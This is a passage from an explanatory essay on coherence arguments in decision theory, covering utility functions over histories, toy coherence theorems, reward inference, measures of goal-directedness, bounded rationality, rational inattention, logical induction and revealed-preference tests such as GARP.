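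U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step by doing what it does, and would score less by doing anything else. If Nadia pays a penny to go from mushroom pizza back to mushroom pizza, this function gives her a point for each swap. It works equally well for a robot that twitches according to a list of random numbers. (The definition needs a small repair if some actions shut the agent down early, because one departure from the policy could then earn many more points later. Giving 0 for every step after the first departure fixes this.)

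Shah concluded that we can't infer that an agent has goals just because a utility function fits its behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his argument as two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It accepts the argument as technically sound, but objects that Shah missed a connection between the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* agrees with Shah that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence.

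None of this contradicts the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which is about preferences between lotteries. A record of what an agent did contains no lotteries. Shah sees the theorem as a way to describe preferences briefly. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, but if the agent's preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten settles all 45. Similarly, ten utilities are enough to rank the infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes. The theorem doesn't restrict what those ten numbers are, so we can't use it to predict what the agent will try to do.

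### States and histories

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, looked for a definition under which observed behaviour could be incoherent. His example in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) is a traveller like Omohundro's, who pays $50 for each of three trips and ends up back in San Francisco. If her utility function covers whole histories, she may like going round in circles, but if it covers only the state of the world at each moment, she seems to have wasted $150, since she could have stayed where she was.

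Limiting utility functions to states would rule out some ordinary goals. A writer might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in any one year can't show whether she has succeeded, because the evidence from earlier years may be gone. A musician who wants to play a whole song won't be satisfied if she plays only the last note and falsely believes she played the rest. Many people also refuse to lie or break promises, so they care how an outcome comes about.

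The traveller can escape the charge even if only states count. She comes home older and with new memories, so she isn't in quite the state she started from. Broome defended the car buyer in the same way, by adding detail to the options. In everyday life people ignore most of this detail. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later, her friends will think she is inconsistent, although only the second offer comes with the memory of a refusal. But no theorem specifies which details to ignore. Ngo concluded that formal coherence is a poor way to predict real behaviour. He later said he was no longer confident in his two definitions, though he stood by the broad argument.

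One critic of Shah answered that training would remove odd preferences over histories, because it usually grades later outcomes and so penalises strategies that go round in circles. Another commenter replied that this supplies a premise Shah had said was missing. If training makes an agent care about outcomes, then facts about training, rather than coherence alone, support the conclusion.

### A measuring stick for preferences

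Wentworth agrees that a utility function chosen to reward whatever happened is trivial. He thinks coherence arguments become nontrivial once we fix in advance which outcomes count and find a resource that can act as a measuring stick. More of this resource must be better, all else equal. Amounts must also add, so that spending $1 and then $2 is equivalent to spending $3.

Suppose someone goes round in a circle as Nadia did, starting with an anchovy pizza and $10 and paying $1 for each swap, to pepperoni, to mushroom and back to anchovy. If each swap is an improvement by a utility function u over toppings and money, then

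u(anchovy, $7) > u(mushroom, $8) > u(pepperoni, $9) > u(anchovy, $10).

But if more money is better, u(anchovy, $10) must be higher than u(anchovy, $7). So either she has no utility function over toppings and money, or more money isn't always better for her. She might still have a utility function over her history of swaps, but the outcomes we fixed at the start don't include that history.

The first condition matters because, if Alice dislikes apples, an observer can't use them to measure how much she wants oranges. But the agent needn't value the resource for its own sake. Robert cared about dollars only because they could save lives, and many other goals also give an agent some use for money or energy. Wentworth expects coherence theorems to yield testable predictions even about a bacterium swimming in search of food, since it has to use limited energy efficiently. Those predictions have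 content because they could be false.

Shah largely accepted this. He agreed that we can learn something about a particular system from coherence theorems once we know which resources it needs. He objected to the more abstract argument that an AI system must be dangerous merely because it is intelligent and coherent. Wentworth concedes that finding a suitable resource is an unsolved problem. Nobody knows how to write a program that would pick out the resources in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics.

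### Caring only about the end

Wentworth later put less weight on resources and more on when the outcomes occur. He and Lorell prove a simple result of this kind in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024). At each step, their agent's action determines its next state with certainty. The agent cares only about its state at a final time T. Its policy gives an action for every state at every time, including states it never reaches.

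Write V(S, T) for the value of ending in state S. The value of being in a state earlier is the best final value that the agent can still reach from there, which we can find by working backwards:

V(S, t) = the highest V(S′, t+1) among the states S′ that it can reach from S in one step.

A policy is optimal if it always moves to a next state with the highest value. *Coherence of Caches and Agents* introduces a related kind of consistency using the example of a program that calculates Fibonacci numbers, where each result must equal the sum of the two before it.

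Now suppose Lena can enter a building by the front door or the side door, and from either door she can go to a red room or a blue room. Her policy is to go to the red room from the front door and the blue room from the side door. The first choice is optimal only if V(red) ≥ V(blue), and the second only if V(blue) ≥ V(red), so the two values must be equal. If the rooms lead on to other places, the final states she would reach from each room must also have equal values.

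Lena might still prefer both the red and blue rooms to a green one. But if she also chooses inconsistently between blue and green, all three rooms must have the same value. The three values must also be equal if her choices form a cycle, so that she picks red over blue at one door, blue over green at another, and green over red at a third.

The theorem is that if such contradictions link all the final states, the policy can be optimal only when those states have equal values, and otherwise it is optimal for some unequal values. To prove the second part, we can group the states that must have equal values, rank each group above any that the policy rejects in its favour, and give higher groups higher numbers. The policy maximises these numbers, which aren't all the same.

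For example, suppose an agent could go anywhere but always stays where it is. Whichever state it starts in, it picks that state over every other, so all the final values must be equal. The agent therefore can't be steering towards any particular ending.

Wentworth and Lorell have to set aside the case of equal values because a constant utility function makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour, just as Shah's function does. They also rule out rewards before the end, because a large enough reward for whatever a policy does at each step would outweigh the final values and make that policy optimal.

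The proof involves no trades and no opponent trying to exploit the agent. Wentworth and Lorell expect it to extend to nearly optimal policies, where contradictory choices would show that two values are close instead of equal. Uncertainty is a more serious limitation, because the proof fails if the agent can't observe the whole state and so can't assign values to earlier states in this way.

In the comments, one reader objected that the theorem starts with utilities over outcomes, while coherence theorems usually try to derive them from preferences. He also thought that making long-term plans that involve a resource is very different from maximising it.

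Another commenter pointed out that the theorem depends on different paths leading to the same state. If the agent always starts in the same place and no two paths ever meet, whatever it does is the best way to reach the state it ends up in. Wentworth accepted this. Recording the past in the state has the same effect. If the final state includes which door Lena used, there are four outcomes instead of two. Her policy is then optimal if "red by the front door" and "blue by the side door" are worth 1 and the other two are worth 0.

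As far as anyone can measure, though, different paths often do lead to the same outcome. Someone who cares only about what a ledger says in 2050 could do as she likes for years and then alter the ledger at the end. An observer still needs to know what the agent would have done in other situations, because seeing Lena walk in once, by one door, reveals no contradiction.

### Goals and mistakes

The theorem assumes that Lena is good at getting what she wants. In 2018 the AI researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped that assumption. They described an agent by a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

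Suppose Greta always chooses tea over coffee. Here are three explanations:

| Account | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How she chooses | What a helper should bring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Picks the higher reward | Tea |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Picks the lower reward | Coffee |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | Picks tea whatever the rewards are | Either |

The same trick works for any agent. If p(R) is the observed policy, we can define an opposite planner q by q(R) = p(−R). Then q(−R) = p(R), so an agent that wants the reverse and always fails would behave identically. The habit planner produces the observed policy whatever its reward function. More observation can't help, because all three accounts match on everything Greta would do in any situation and differ only on what would be good for her.

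If simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces an account, the second and third accounts are simple, though most people would reject them as needlessly strange. The anti-rational account is the rational one with a couple of minus signs added. The habit account needs only a program for Greta's behaviour, and every other account must also produce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the correct account of a real person is probably longer, because it has to separate her desires from her biases as well as predict what she does. An observer who chooses the simplest account could therefore choose a wrong one.

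To do better, the observer has to assume something about how behaviour relates to desires. One possible assumption is that people usually choose well when their options are simple and they have time to think. Another is that regret is a sign of a mistake. Greta's statement that she wishes she had ordered coffee is evidence of what she wants only if the observer assumes that her words reflect her desires, because speaking is also behaviour and she could have said it out of habit.

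Wentworth's measuring stick is another such assumption. If Greta pays for her tea and we assume that she wants money, she can't be someone who wants nothing, or someone who hates money but always fails to get rid of it. She might still be wrong about tea, even if she is sensible about money.

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for inferring an agent's rewards from its behaviour. These methods have to assume a planner, and a common choice is one that makes random errors:

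P(tea) = e^(β·R(tea)) / (e^(β·R(tea)) + e^(β·R(coffee))).

A higher β means fewer errors. If Greta picks tea 88% of the time, the difference between her rewards is about 2 when β is 1 and about 1 when β is 2. An observer who assumes the wrong β will get the scale wrong but the order right. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate found in 2023 that this planner is robust to some errors about how the agent chooses, but that the standard models are not robust to a wrong assumption about how much the agent discounts the future. Suppose Greta takes £100 today instead of £150 next year because she is impatient. An observer who assumes she is patient will infer that she prefers £100 to £150.

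Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan concluded in 2022 that, in the worst case, a tiny error in the model of a person can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under conditions they considered reasonable, the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model.

### Coherence as a matter of degree

Even if some utility function fits every agent, it may explain some agents much better than others. The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposed a measure based on this idea, which Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare with their own. Slightly simplified, an agent's score is the highest value, over all utility functions u, of

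(length of the shortest policy that does at least as well by u) − (length of u).

Here length again means the length of the shortest program. A strong chess program scores highly because the rules for winning are much shorter than any program that plays as well. Shah's utility function gives the agent a score near zero, because it is about as long as the policy it rewards. The theory that the chess program wants to lose also scores poorly, because a very short program could resign every game. So the measure avoids both the triviality problem and the anti-rational account, but only by assuming that agents are good at getting what they want. A beginner who badly wants to win and always loses would score low. Also, nobody can compute the measure in general, because no method finds the shortest program for every task.

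*Measuring coherence of policies in toy environments* (2024) offers a more practical definition:

coherence of π = P(π if we pick a random reward function and then an optimal policy for it) / P(π if we pick a policy at random).

For example, suppose there are two towns, and in each one a traveller either stays or leaves. There are four possible policies, so each has probability 1/4 if we pick one at random. If we give each town a random reward, the best policy is to go to the better town and stay there. Each of the two policies that settle in one particular town therefore has probability 1/2 of being best, and a coherence of 2. Always staying and always leaving both have a coherence of 0.

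Larger environments have too many policies to count, so the experimenters trained a classifier to guess which of the two methods had produced a policy. If both methods are equally common and the classifier assigns probability q to the reward method, the coherence is q/(1 − q). In the example with two towns, q is 2/3 for a policy that settles in one of them.

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 environments with ten states and four actions each. For half of them, they assigned random rewards to a random number of transitions and found optimal policies. For the rest, they generated random policies. The most useful feature for telling the two kinds of policy apart was how often a policy stayed in the same state, followed by how many other states it could reach from the ones it visited. Optimal policies tended to stay in the same state less often and keep more states within reach. However, this result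 depends on the environment. When actions had random effects, the optimal policies for 10,000 random reward functions were spread almost evenly over the possible policies, so an optimal policy was hard to tell from a random one.

They then moved to a video game in which a taxi collects and delivers passengers. *Measuring coherence and goal directedness in RL policies*, a post on this stage of the project, reported that the classifiers correctly judged new policies that intuitively seemed coherent or incoherent, but Xu and Rivera's paper calls these tests inconclusive.

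One test clearly failed. The researchers changed 70 to 80 actions in trained taxi policies, so that the taxi got stuck in loops and its policy was not optimal for any values of the kind Wentworth has in mind. The classifiers rated the damaged policies about the same as the originals. The ratings also stayed the same when they changed every action but kept the taxi still wherever it had been still before. The classifiers had apparently learned to measure how often the taxi stayed still.

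Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on maths problems. Some versions learned from every token (a word or part of a word) and others from only one or ten random tokens in each sequence. A classifier could distinguish these versions by their internal activity, even when they had trained on a different set of maths problems. Sparse training therefore leaves a detectable trace, but this is weak evidence about goals because the experiment didn't test whether sparse training makes a model pursue a goal.

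*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) defines a policy's coherence by how consistently its own future results influence its present choice. Suppose a chess program learns from amateur games to predict the moves that winners make. It might avoid a daring opening because amateurs usually blunder later, even though the program itself would not. The paper's remedy is to recalculate each choice using the policy's own future behaviour and repeat this until nothing changes, which takes at most T rounds in a task with T steps. A policy that is coherent in this sense needn't be the one with the highest return.

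In 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a different approach, for measuring whether AI systems fail systematically or unpredictably. It separates errors that a model repeats from errors that vary between attempts, and rates a model as more incoherent when a larger share of its errors vary. By this standard, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is coherent, even if its answers to different questions fit no single goal.

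## What happens when thinking itself has a cost?

The theorems and money pumps described so far mostly treat thinking as free. Suppose instead that Nadia loses one cent each time a trader takes her round her circle of pizzas, and that checking an offer for this kind of trap costs her two cents' worth of effort. If she has to check each offer separately, she does better to stay inconsistent and lose the cent. If a single check would sort out her preferences for good, it pays once she expects to go round more than twice. (She could refuse every offer without thinking, but then she would miss the good ones.)

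A strategy is dominated only if a better one is available, and Nadia can't trade consistently without extra thinking. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky acknowledges that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems, because considering every possibility takes too many resources.

### The value of a computation

The economist Herbert Simon proposed studying how agents behave when they have limited time and ability to deliberate, which he called bounded rationality. Russell and Subramanian write in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that he worked mainly on satisficing, in which an agent searches until it finds something that meets a preset aspiration level.

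Suppose Hana is looking for a flat. She rates each flat she views from 0 to 100, with every rating equally likely, and each viewing takes effort worth 2 points to her. If the best flat she has seen rates a, one more viewing improves on it by (100 − a)²/200 points on average. This gain equals the effort of a viewing when a is 80, so she should take the first flat she rates 80 or more. If she saw two flats together, she would take one rated 95 over one rated 82. But if she sees the 82 first, she takes it and never sees the 95. An observer who knows that both flats were on the market might call her inconsistent, although she is maximising her rating minus her effort.

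Russell and Subramanian say that Simon's approach gave the best aspiration level for certain problems, but no general guidance on how to design an agent. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good described the broader aim of maximising expected utility minus the cost of deliberation. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied this idea to single steps of reasoning, defining the value of a computation as the average improvement it makes to the agent's choice, minus the cost of the time it takes.

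For example, suppose Robert can fund either an ambulance that will save 10 people or a scanner that will save 4 or 12, with equal probability. He has the figures to work out which, but it would take an afternoon. If he skips the calculation, he funds the ambulance, because the scanner saves only 8 people on average. If he does the calculation, he funds the scanner when it would save 12 and the ambulance otherwise, so he expects to save (12 + 10)/2 = 11. The calculation therefore saves one more life on average. If he could save half a life on average by spending the afternoon on other decisions, the shadow price of the afternoon is half a life, and he should do the calculation. But if the scanner would save either 4 or 9, he would fund the ambulance whatever he found, so the calculation would be worth nothing.

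### Who decides how long to think?

Deciding whether to spend the afternoon also takes Robert time. He could first ask whether that decision deserves his time, and so on without end. Russell and Subramanian argue that finding the best combination of reasoning and action for every decision is often harder than solving the original problem. Designers of chess programs avoid this difficulty with rough rules, such as a limit on how many moves ahead to look. These rules work well in practice, but there is no reason to think they are optimal.

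Russell and Subramanian's own reply is to stop looking for the best action, or the best reasoning, and look for the best program. A program is bounded-optimal for a given machine if no other program on that machine would do better:

l* = the program l in L(M) with the highest V(l, M, E).

Here M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, E is the range of situations it may face, and V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs the program l. V already accounts for the time l spends thinking, because it measures what actually happens.

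A chess program that searches every line to the end would choose the right move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and lose on the clock. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them has the best expected results under tournament rules. That program may or may not reason about its own deliberation. If such reasoning wasted time, a program that did less of it would win more games.

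The utility function in this definition belongs to whoever is judging the program. Russell and Subramanian note that the program may contain an explicit version of it but doesn't have to. So a bounded-optimal agent scores as high on that utility function as any available program could, but its own choices may still violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

They illustrate this with a machine that sorts letters by postcode. Suppose it has three ways of reading an address, and a correct reading is worth 1:

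| Method | Time | Chance of being right | Value if a second costs 0.01 | If it costs 0.05 | If it costs 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quick | 1 second | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Medium | 3 seconds | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Slow | 8 seconds | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.50 | −0.30 |

When each second of thinking lowers the score by a fixed amount, the best program uses the single method with the highest score after that deduction. Now suppose there is no deduction for time, but the next letter will arrive at a random moment in the next ten seconds, and the machine must act when it does. The medium method alone scores 0.56, since it finishes in time on 70% of letters. Running the quick method first and then the medium one scores 0.66, because the machine usually has a rough answer to use if the medium method doesn't finish. This is the best program available, but it may send two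 identical letters to different bins because the next letter came sooner in one case.

Someone still has to find the best program. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, point out that Russell's approach moves the decision from the agent to its designer, and that bounded-optimal agents are hard to design in general. The approach helps if a designer can find a program once and use it for millions of decisions, but it doesn't help Robert decide what to do this afternoon.

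Russell and Subramanian also have a partial answer for an agent that doesn't know how long it has. It can run the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, then 8, and use the latest answer when time runs out. The runs so far always take less than twice as long as the last one, and the real deadline may fall between two of the doublings, which adds at most another factor of two. So on a machine four times as fast, this program does at least as well as one designed for the actual pattern of deadlines. The agent gives up a known amount of speed but doesn't have to decide how long to think. If no signal announces the deadline and each second of thinking makes the outcome worse, it still needs a rule for when to stop, such as an aspiration level like Hana's.

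### Paying for attention

Economists have a more specific model of costly thinking, called rational inattention. The agent chooses what to find out, and how accurately, so as to maximise

expected utility − λ × information processed.

The model measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p·ln p, where p is the probability of each possible state of the world. The information processed is the average amount by which looking reduces entropy. Learning the result of a fair coin toss provides ln 2, or about 0.69, units of information. The constant λ is the utility the agent gives up per unit of information. If the agent instead has a fixed amount of attention, λ is the shadow price of that attention, the rate at which utility would rise if the agent had slightly more.

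Suppose Ivan can buy shares in one of two companies that fought each other in court. The winner's shares will gain him £20 and the loser's nothing, and he thinks each is equally likely to have won. The judgment is public but hard to read, and reading it costs him λ = £10 per unit of information. If he doesn't read it, he gains £10 on average. If he reads until he is certain, he gains £20 minus £6.93 for the reading, or £13.07. His best plan is to read just enough to be right 88% of the time, which uses about 0.33 units and leaves him with £14.34 on average.

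Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out how such an agent chooses in general. If option i is worth u_i in the actual state of the world, the agent chooses it with probability

P(i | state) = P(i)·e^(u_i/λ) / Σ_j P(j)·e^(u_j/λ).

P(i) is how often the agent chooses option i, averaged over all possible states. The agent chooses these averages as part of its plan to maximise the expected value of ln Σ_j P(j)·e^(u_j/λ), so they reflect what it believed before looking. The agent almost always picks the best option when attention takes almost no effort, and goes by its prior beliefs when attention takes a great deal of effort.

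When the options look equally good beforehand, the P(i) cancel and the formula becomes the one for random errors in inverse reinforcement learning, with 1/λ in place of β. An observer who knows only that Greta picked tea 88% of the time can't tell whether her other choices were slips or a sensible way to save effort.

The P(i) make a difference when someone changes the menu. Suppose now that only one company interests Ivan, that it is equally likely to have won or lost, and that λ is still £10. These are his gains compared with keeping cash:

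| | The company won | The company lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep cash | £0 | £0 |
| Buy shares | £5 | −£15 |
| Bet against the company | −£40 | £40 |

If he can only keep cash or buy shares, knowing the result for certain is worth £2.50 to him on average but costs £6.93. The formula shows that a partial reading isn't worthwhile either, so he always keeps cash. Once he can also bet against the company, the result matters a great deal, so he reads the judgment carefully. He then buys the shares about 99% of the time if the company won, and nearly always bets against it if it lost. Adding the bet raises his overall chance of buying shares from zero to almost a half.

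If an agent always picks its favourite option, adding a new option can't make it more likely to choose an existing one. The same is true if its tastes vary at random, as long as the variation doesn't depend on which options are available. Ivan does become more likely to choose an existing option when a new one is added, even though he maximises one utility function throughout.

*Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2011), an earlier version of the same work, describes another way the available options affect choice. Suppose a commuter chooses equally often between a car and a red bus, and then a blue bus is added that is identical except for its colour. Under the usual random-error formula, the commuter would choose each option a third of the time, so the buses' combined share would rise from half to two-thirds. An inattentive agent treats the two buses as one option and still drives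 half the time.

The exact formula depends on measuring information by entropy. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) showed that, for a given set of prior beliefs, the model with other information costs can produce the same choices as any of a broad class of models in which tastes vary at random. An observer therefore needs to see choices in more than one situation to tell inattention from randomly varying tastes.

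### Telling inattention from inconsistency

*Measuring and Modeling Attention* (Caplin, 2016) points out that ordinary records of choices mix up what people want with what they noticed. If someone buys the worse of two insurance policies, she may prefer it or she may not have read the terms. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) applies two tests to richer data, which show how often a person chooses each option in each true state of the world.

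The "no improving action switches" test checks whether a person made good use of what they learned. Suppose a screen is equally likely to be mostly red or mostly blue, and Ivan wins a prize for naming the colour. If he says "red" on 40% of the red screens and 60% of the blue ones, he is right 40% of the time, and reversing his answers would make him right 60% of the time. The effort of looking can't justify his answers, because he has already made that effort by the time he chooses.

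The other test, "no improving attention cycles", is whether he put his attention where it was worth most. Suppose the prize is £1 in some rounds and £5 in others, and he is right 90% of the time for £1 but only 70% of the time for £5. One round of each gives him £0.90 + £3.50 = £4.40 on average. If he had swapped his ways of looking at the two screens, he would have expected £0.70 + £4.50 = £5.20. The swap would have taken the same total effort, so the effort of attention can't explain what he did, however that effort is measured. With more than two kinds of round, the test applies to any reshuffling of attention among them.

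Some cost of information explains the data if and only if they pass both tests. In simple cases, Caplin and Dean's subjects adjusted their attention to incentives as the theory requires.

So an agent in the model can have a utility function even when its choices are random and depend on the menu. The function is over outcomes, and the agent maximises expected utility minus a cost of attention. Some behaviour would refute this model, which isn't true of Shah's utility function over histories. But the tests require the experimenter to know what the prizes are worth to the person, so they don't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating desires from mistakes. Someone who says "red" every time without looking also passes both tests, because a high enough cost of attention would explain that behaviour.

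### Values that have gone out of date

Agents also save effort by storing, or caching, the results of earlier thinking. The time Wentworth's program takes to compute the nth Fibonacci number grows exponentially with n, but only linearly if the program stores each result. He suggests that agents similarly store values for how useful each situation is for reaching their goals. People also take such values from others. For example, someone who hears that broccoli is healthy may come to value it without working out why.

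One stored value can be wrong while the others are right. Suppose Tomas, a courier, keeps notes of the quickest time to the depot from his home and from each junction. The bridge and the tunnel are both 5 minutes from his home. The bridge is 10 minutes from the depot and the tunnel is 12, so for home he has written "15 minutes, by the bridge". Then roadworks add 10 minutes to the road from the bridge to the depot. The quickest route from the bridge is now through the tunnel, 3 minutes away, so he changes his note for the bridge to 15 minutes but forgets to change the one for home. The next morning he drives to the bridge, turns off towards the tunnel, and reaches the depot after 20 minutes. Going straight to the tunnel would have taken 17.

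Tomas wants only to reach the depot quickly, yet he drives towards the bridge and then away from it. He could find the mistake by comparing his noted times from home, the bridge and the tunnel. The time from home should be 17 minutes, which is 5 more than the shorter of the other two, but he wrote 15. Wentworth emphasises that such checks are local, and that the rule linking neighbouring values is the same for any final goal. A wrong value matters only if the agent's path leads through it.

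But Tomas may be right not to check. If going over all his notes takes 2 minutes every morning, and a change like this delays him by 3 minutes one morning in ten, checking would save only 0.3 minutes a day on average. It makes more sense to check only when he has some easily noticed sign that a road has changed.

### Coherence against limited opponents

Thinking also takes time and effort when an agent already has all the evidence. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. Probability theory requires an agent to be at least as sure of a claim as of anything that implies it. So an agent that obeys the theory perfectly must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has calculated the digit.

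*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this requirement with a weaker one that a computer can meet. Its reasoner sets a price each day for shares in mathematical statements. A share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a credence of 50%. Traders buy and sell at these prices while a slow process proves theorems one after another. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss counts as possible if the theorems proved so far don't rule it out.

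For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, then makes 50 cents a day with no risk. A trader can also profit from inconsistent prices for statements that nobody ever proves. Suppose "A or B" is a theorem but neither A nor B is, and shares in A and B cost 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and must be worth at least $10.

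A reasoner meets the logical induction criterion if it can't be exploited by any trader whose strategy is computable in polynomial time. This means that the number of steps needed to compute the strategy grows no faster than a fixed power of the day's number. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion. They prove that the price of each statement approaches a limit, and that these limits form a coherent set of probabilities. If someone can easily list a series of theorems whose proofs take 1 day, 10 days, 100 days and so on, the reasoner also eventually learns to price each new one near $1 on the day it is listed, long before it is proved.

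The reasoner can contradict itself at any finite time. The criterion allows a trader to make a million dollars, but not to make unlimited profits at bounded risk. It also doesn't protect the reasoner from traders with more computing power. Suppose that on day n the question is whether binary digit number 2ⁿ of π is a 1, and no fast method can predict these digits. The prices will settle near 50 cents, so a trader with enough computing power to calculate the digits could make about 50 cents a day forever. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time as the limit on traders for convenience, and say that a stricter limit would give a faster but less capable reasoner.

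They call their algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how soon its beliefs become reasonable. It also has no method for choosing what to think about, so it doesn't solve Robert's problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need. It also highlights an open problem that Russell and Wefald discussed in 1991, that of revising the axioms of rationality for limited agents without making those agents count as incoherent.

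Logical induction, like the Dutch book arguments, is about beliefs. Oesterheld and colleagues developed a theory of choices in the same spirit. Their agent faces a series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives the actual reward, a number between 0 and 1. It also has a set of hypotheses, which work like rival advisers. Each one recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent counts as rational if it meets two conditions:

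- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its advice, and the total reward in those tests falls short of what the hypothesis promised by an ever-growing amount.

Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a known sum x_t or the value of binary digit number 2ᵗ of π. Standard theory requires it to calculate the digit, which it can't do. One hypothesis recommends the known sum and predicts a reward of x_t. This prediction is always right, so the agent can't go on rejecting the hypothesis, and its estimates must eventually be at least x_t. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and predicts a reward slightly below 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits, following this hypothesis earns more than predicted on average, so the agent's estimates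 must also approach at least 1/2. Since those estimates can't be too high on average, the agent must earn the larger of x_t and 1/2. It can do that only by taking the known sum when x_t is above 1/2 and the digit when x_t is below 1/2, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

The same reasoning limits money pumps. If one option guarantees some reward in every round, and the agent can easily identify that option and calculate the guarantee, the agent's average reward will eventually be at least as high as the average guarantee. Its total losses can still grow without limit. For example, an agent that loses a cent on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on loses 100 cents in the first 10,000 rounds and keeps losing money after that, but its average loss per round shrinks to zero.

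Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by holding an auction in every round, in which hypotheses bid for the right to choose. The winner pays the reward it promised and keeps the reward it actually earns, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. This offers another reply to the regress about how much to think, because the agent tries out methods and records how well they do instead of calculating in advance which ones deserve its time. Such agents are easier to design than bounded-optimal ones, but they are guaranteed to behave sensibly only in the limit. The theory starts with numerical rewards, so it doesn't derive a utility function from anything simpler, and its agent considers only the current round. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could guarantee the kind of coherence that logical inductors reach.

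They also prove that, apart from some trivial cases, an agent can meet this standard only if it has more computing power than the hypotheses it tests, though slightly more can be enough. It therefore can't meet the standard against all hypotheses that have as much computing power as it does.

### Coherent to whom?

Yudkowsky makes a similar informal claim about powerful AI systems. Such a system might go in circles because avoiding them is too hard to compute. If so, he says, people won't notice the circles either, and it may make sense for them to treat the system's preferences as coherent. The claim is plausible for mistakes that only a stronger reasoner could find. For example, people can't improve on the moves of a chess program that beats every human player, and they predict the result well by assuming that the program wants to win.

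However, noticing a mistake can be much easier than avoiding it. Tomas might need hours to plan the best route through a large city, but anyone who followed him could see that he drove to the bridge and turned away. An observer also has hindsight. If a system makes a series of trades and ends up with the same goods but less money, an observer can see the loss in its accounts, even if the trap was hard to foresee.

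A weaker observer can set a problem to which only she knows the answer. With an ordinary computer, she can multiply two large primes and ask a much stronger system for the probability that the smaller one ends in 7. If the system can't factor the product, a sensible answer is about 25%, since large primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9. But the product determines the smaller prime's last digit, so 25% contradicts arithmetic that the system accepts. The observer can see this incoherence because she chose the primes, although she couldn't have factored their product either.

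## Do people, animals and public bodies keep to one exchange rate?

A shopper's receipts can reveal an inconsistency that she never noticed. Suppose Dora spends £12 on fruit in each of two weeks:

| | Apples, per kilo | Pears, per kilo | Dora buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Week 1 | £2 | £1 | 5 kg apples, 2 kg pears | £10.50 |
| Week 2 | £1 | £2 | 3 kg apples, 4.5 kg pears | £9 |

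In week 1 she could have bought the second basket and kept £1.50, so she seems to prefer the first. In week 2 she could have bought the first basket and kept £3, so she seems to prefer the second. No utility function that increases with apples and pears fits both weeks.

Economists look for contradictions like this with the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Let x_i be the basket an agent buys on occasion i, and let p_i·x_i be its cost at that day's prices. The purchase directly reveals that x_i is at least as good as x_j if

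p_i·x_i ≥ p_i·x_j,

because the agent could have afforded x_j. These comparisons can form chains. GARP requires that if a chain leads from x_i to x_j, then x_i did not cost less than x_j on the day the agent bought x_j. Dora breaks this rule with a chain of one step.

In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function that increases with every good fits all of them. Requiring utility to increase rules out constant functions, which fit any purchases. Purchases can violate GARP only if the budgets cross. If Dora had had more money in week 2 at the same prices, nothing she bought then could have contradicted her week 1 purchases.

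### How much money does inconsistency waste?

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so a single slip counts as much as complete confusion. Afriat's efficiency index measures how badly the agent fails. We compare each basket only with those that cost less than some fraction e of what the agent spent, and look for the largest e at which no contradiction remains. For Dora this is 10.50/12 = 0.875, because at that point we no longer compare her week 1 basket with the second one. Roughly, some utility function fits her choices if we allow her to have wasted up to 12.5% of her money each week.

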